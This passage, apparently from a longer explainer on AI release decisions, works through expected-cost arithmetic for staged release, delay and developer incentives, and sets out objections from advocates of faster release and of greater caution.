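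Releasing a model in stages changes the decision by reducing the harm. If a small first stage would limit an outlier's harm to $10 million, even the flagged model would do $3 million of harm on average, which is less than a month's delay would cost. This argument fails if the harm would appear only after the model had reached everyone.

A developer that considers only its own interests may choose a much higher threshold. Suppose the delay would cost it $50 million in sales, and it expects to pay for only a tenth of the $500 million of harm. Its threshold would then be 100%, so it would gain nothing by delaying even a model it knew was an outlier. This is a strong reason to give someone else a say in the decision.

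People who favour faster release can object that this method makes it too easy to justify delay. Anyone who imagines a 1 in 10,000 chance of a trillion-dollar disaster can claim an expected harm of $100 million, enough to hold back any model in this example. Delay also harms people, and $20 million could be far too low an estimate of that harm if the model would help doctors find cancers earlier or engineers fix security flaws.

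People who favour more caution can object that money is a poor measure of deaths or irreversible damage, and that small risks accumulate. If developers release 50 models, each with a 1.2% chance of being an outlier, the chance that at least one is an outlier is 45%. On the figures above, releasing all 50 would still be better, because the expected harm is $300 million, while delaying each model by a month would cost $1 billion in total. But if an outlier would do more than about $1.7 billion of harm, delaying them all would be better.
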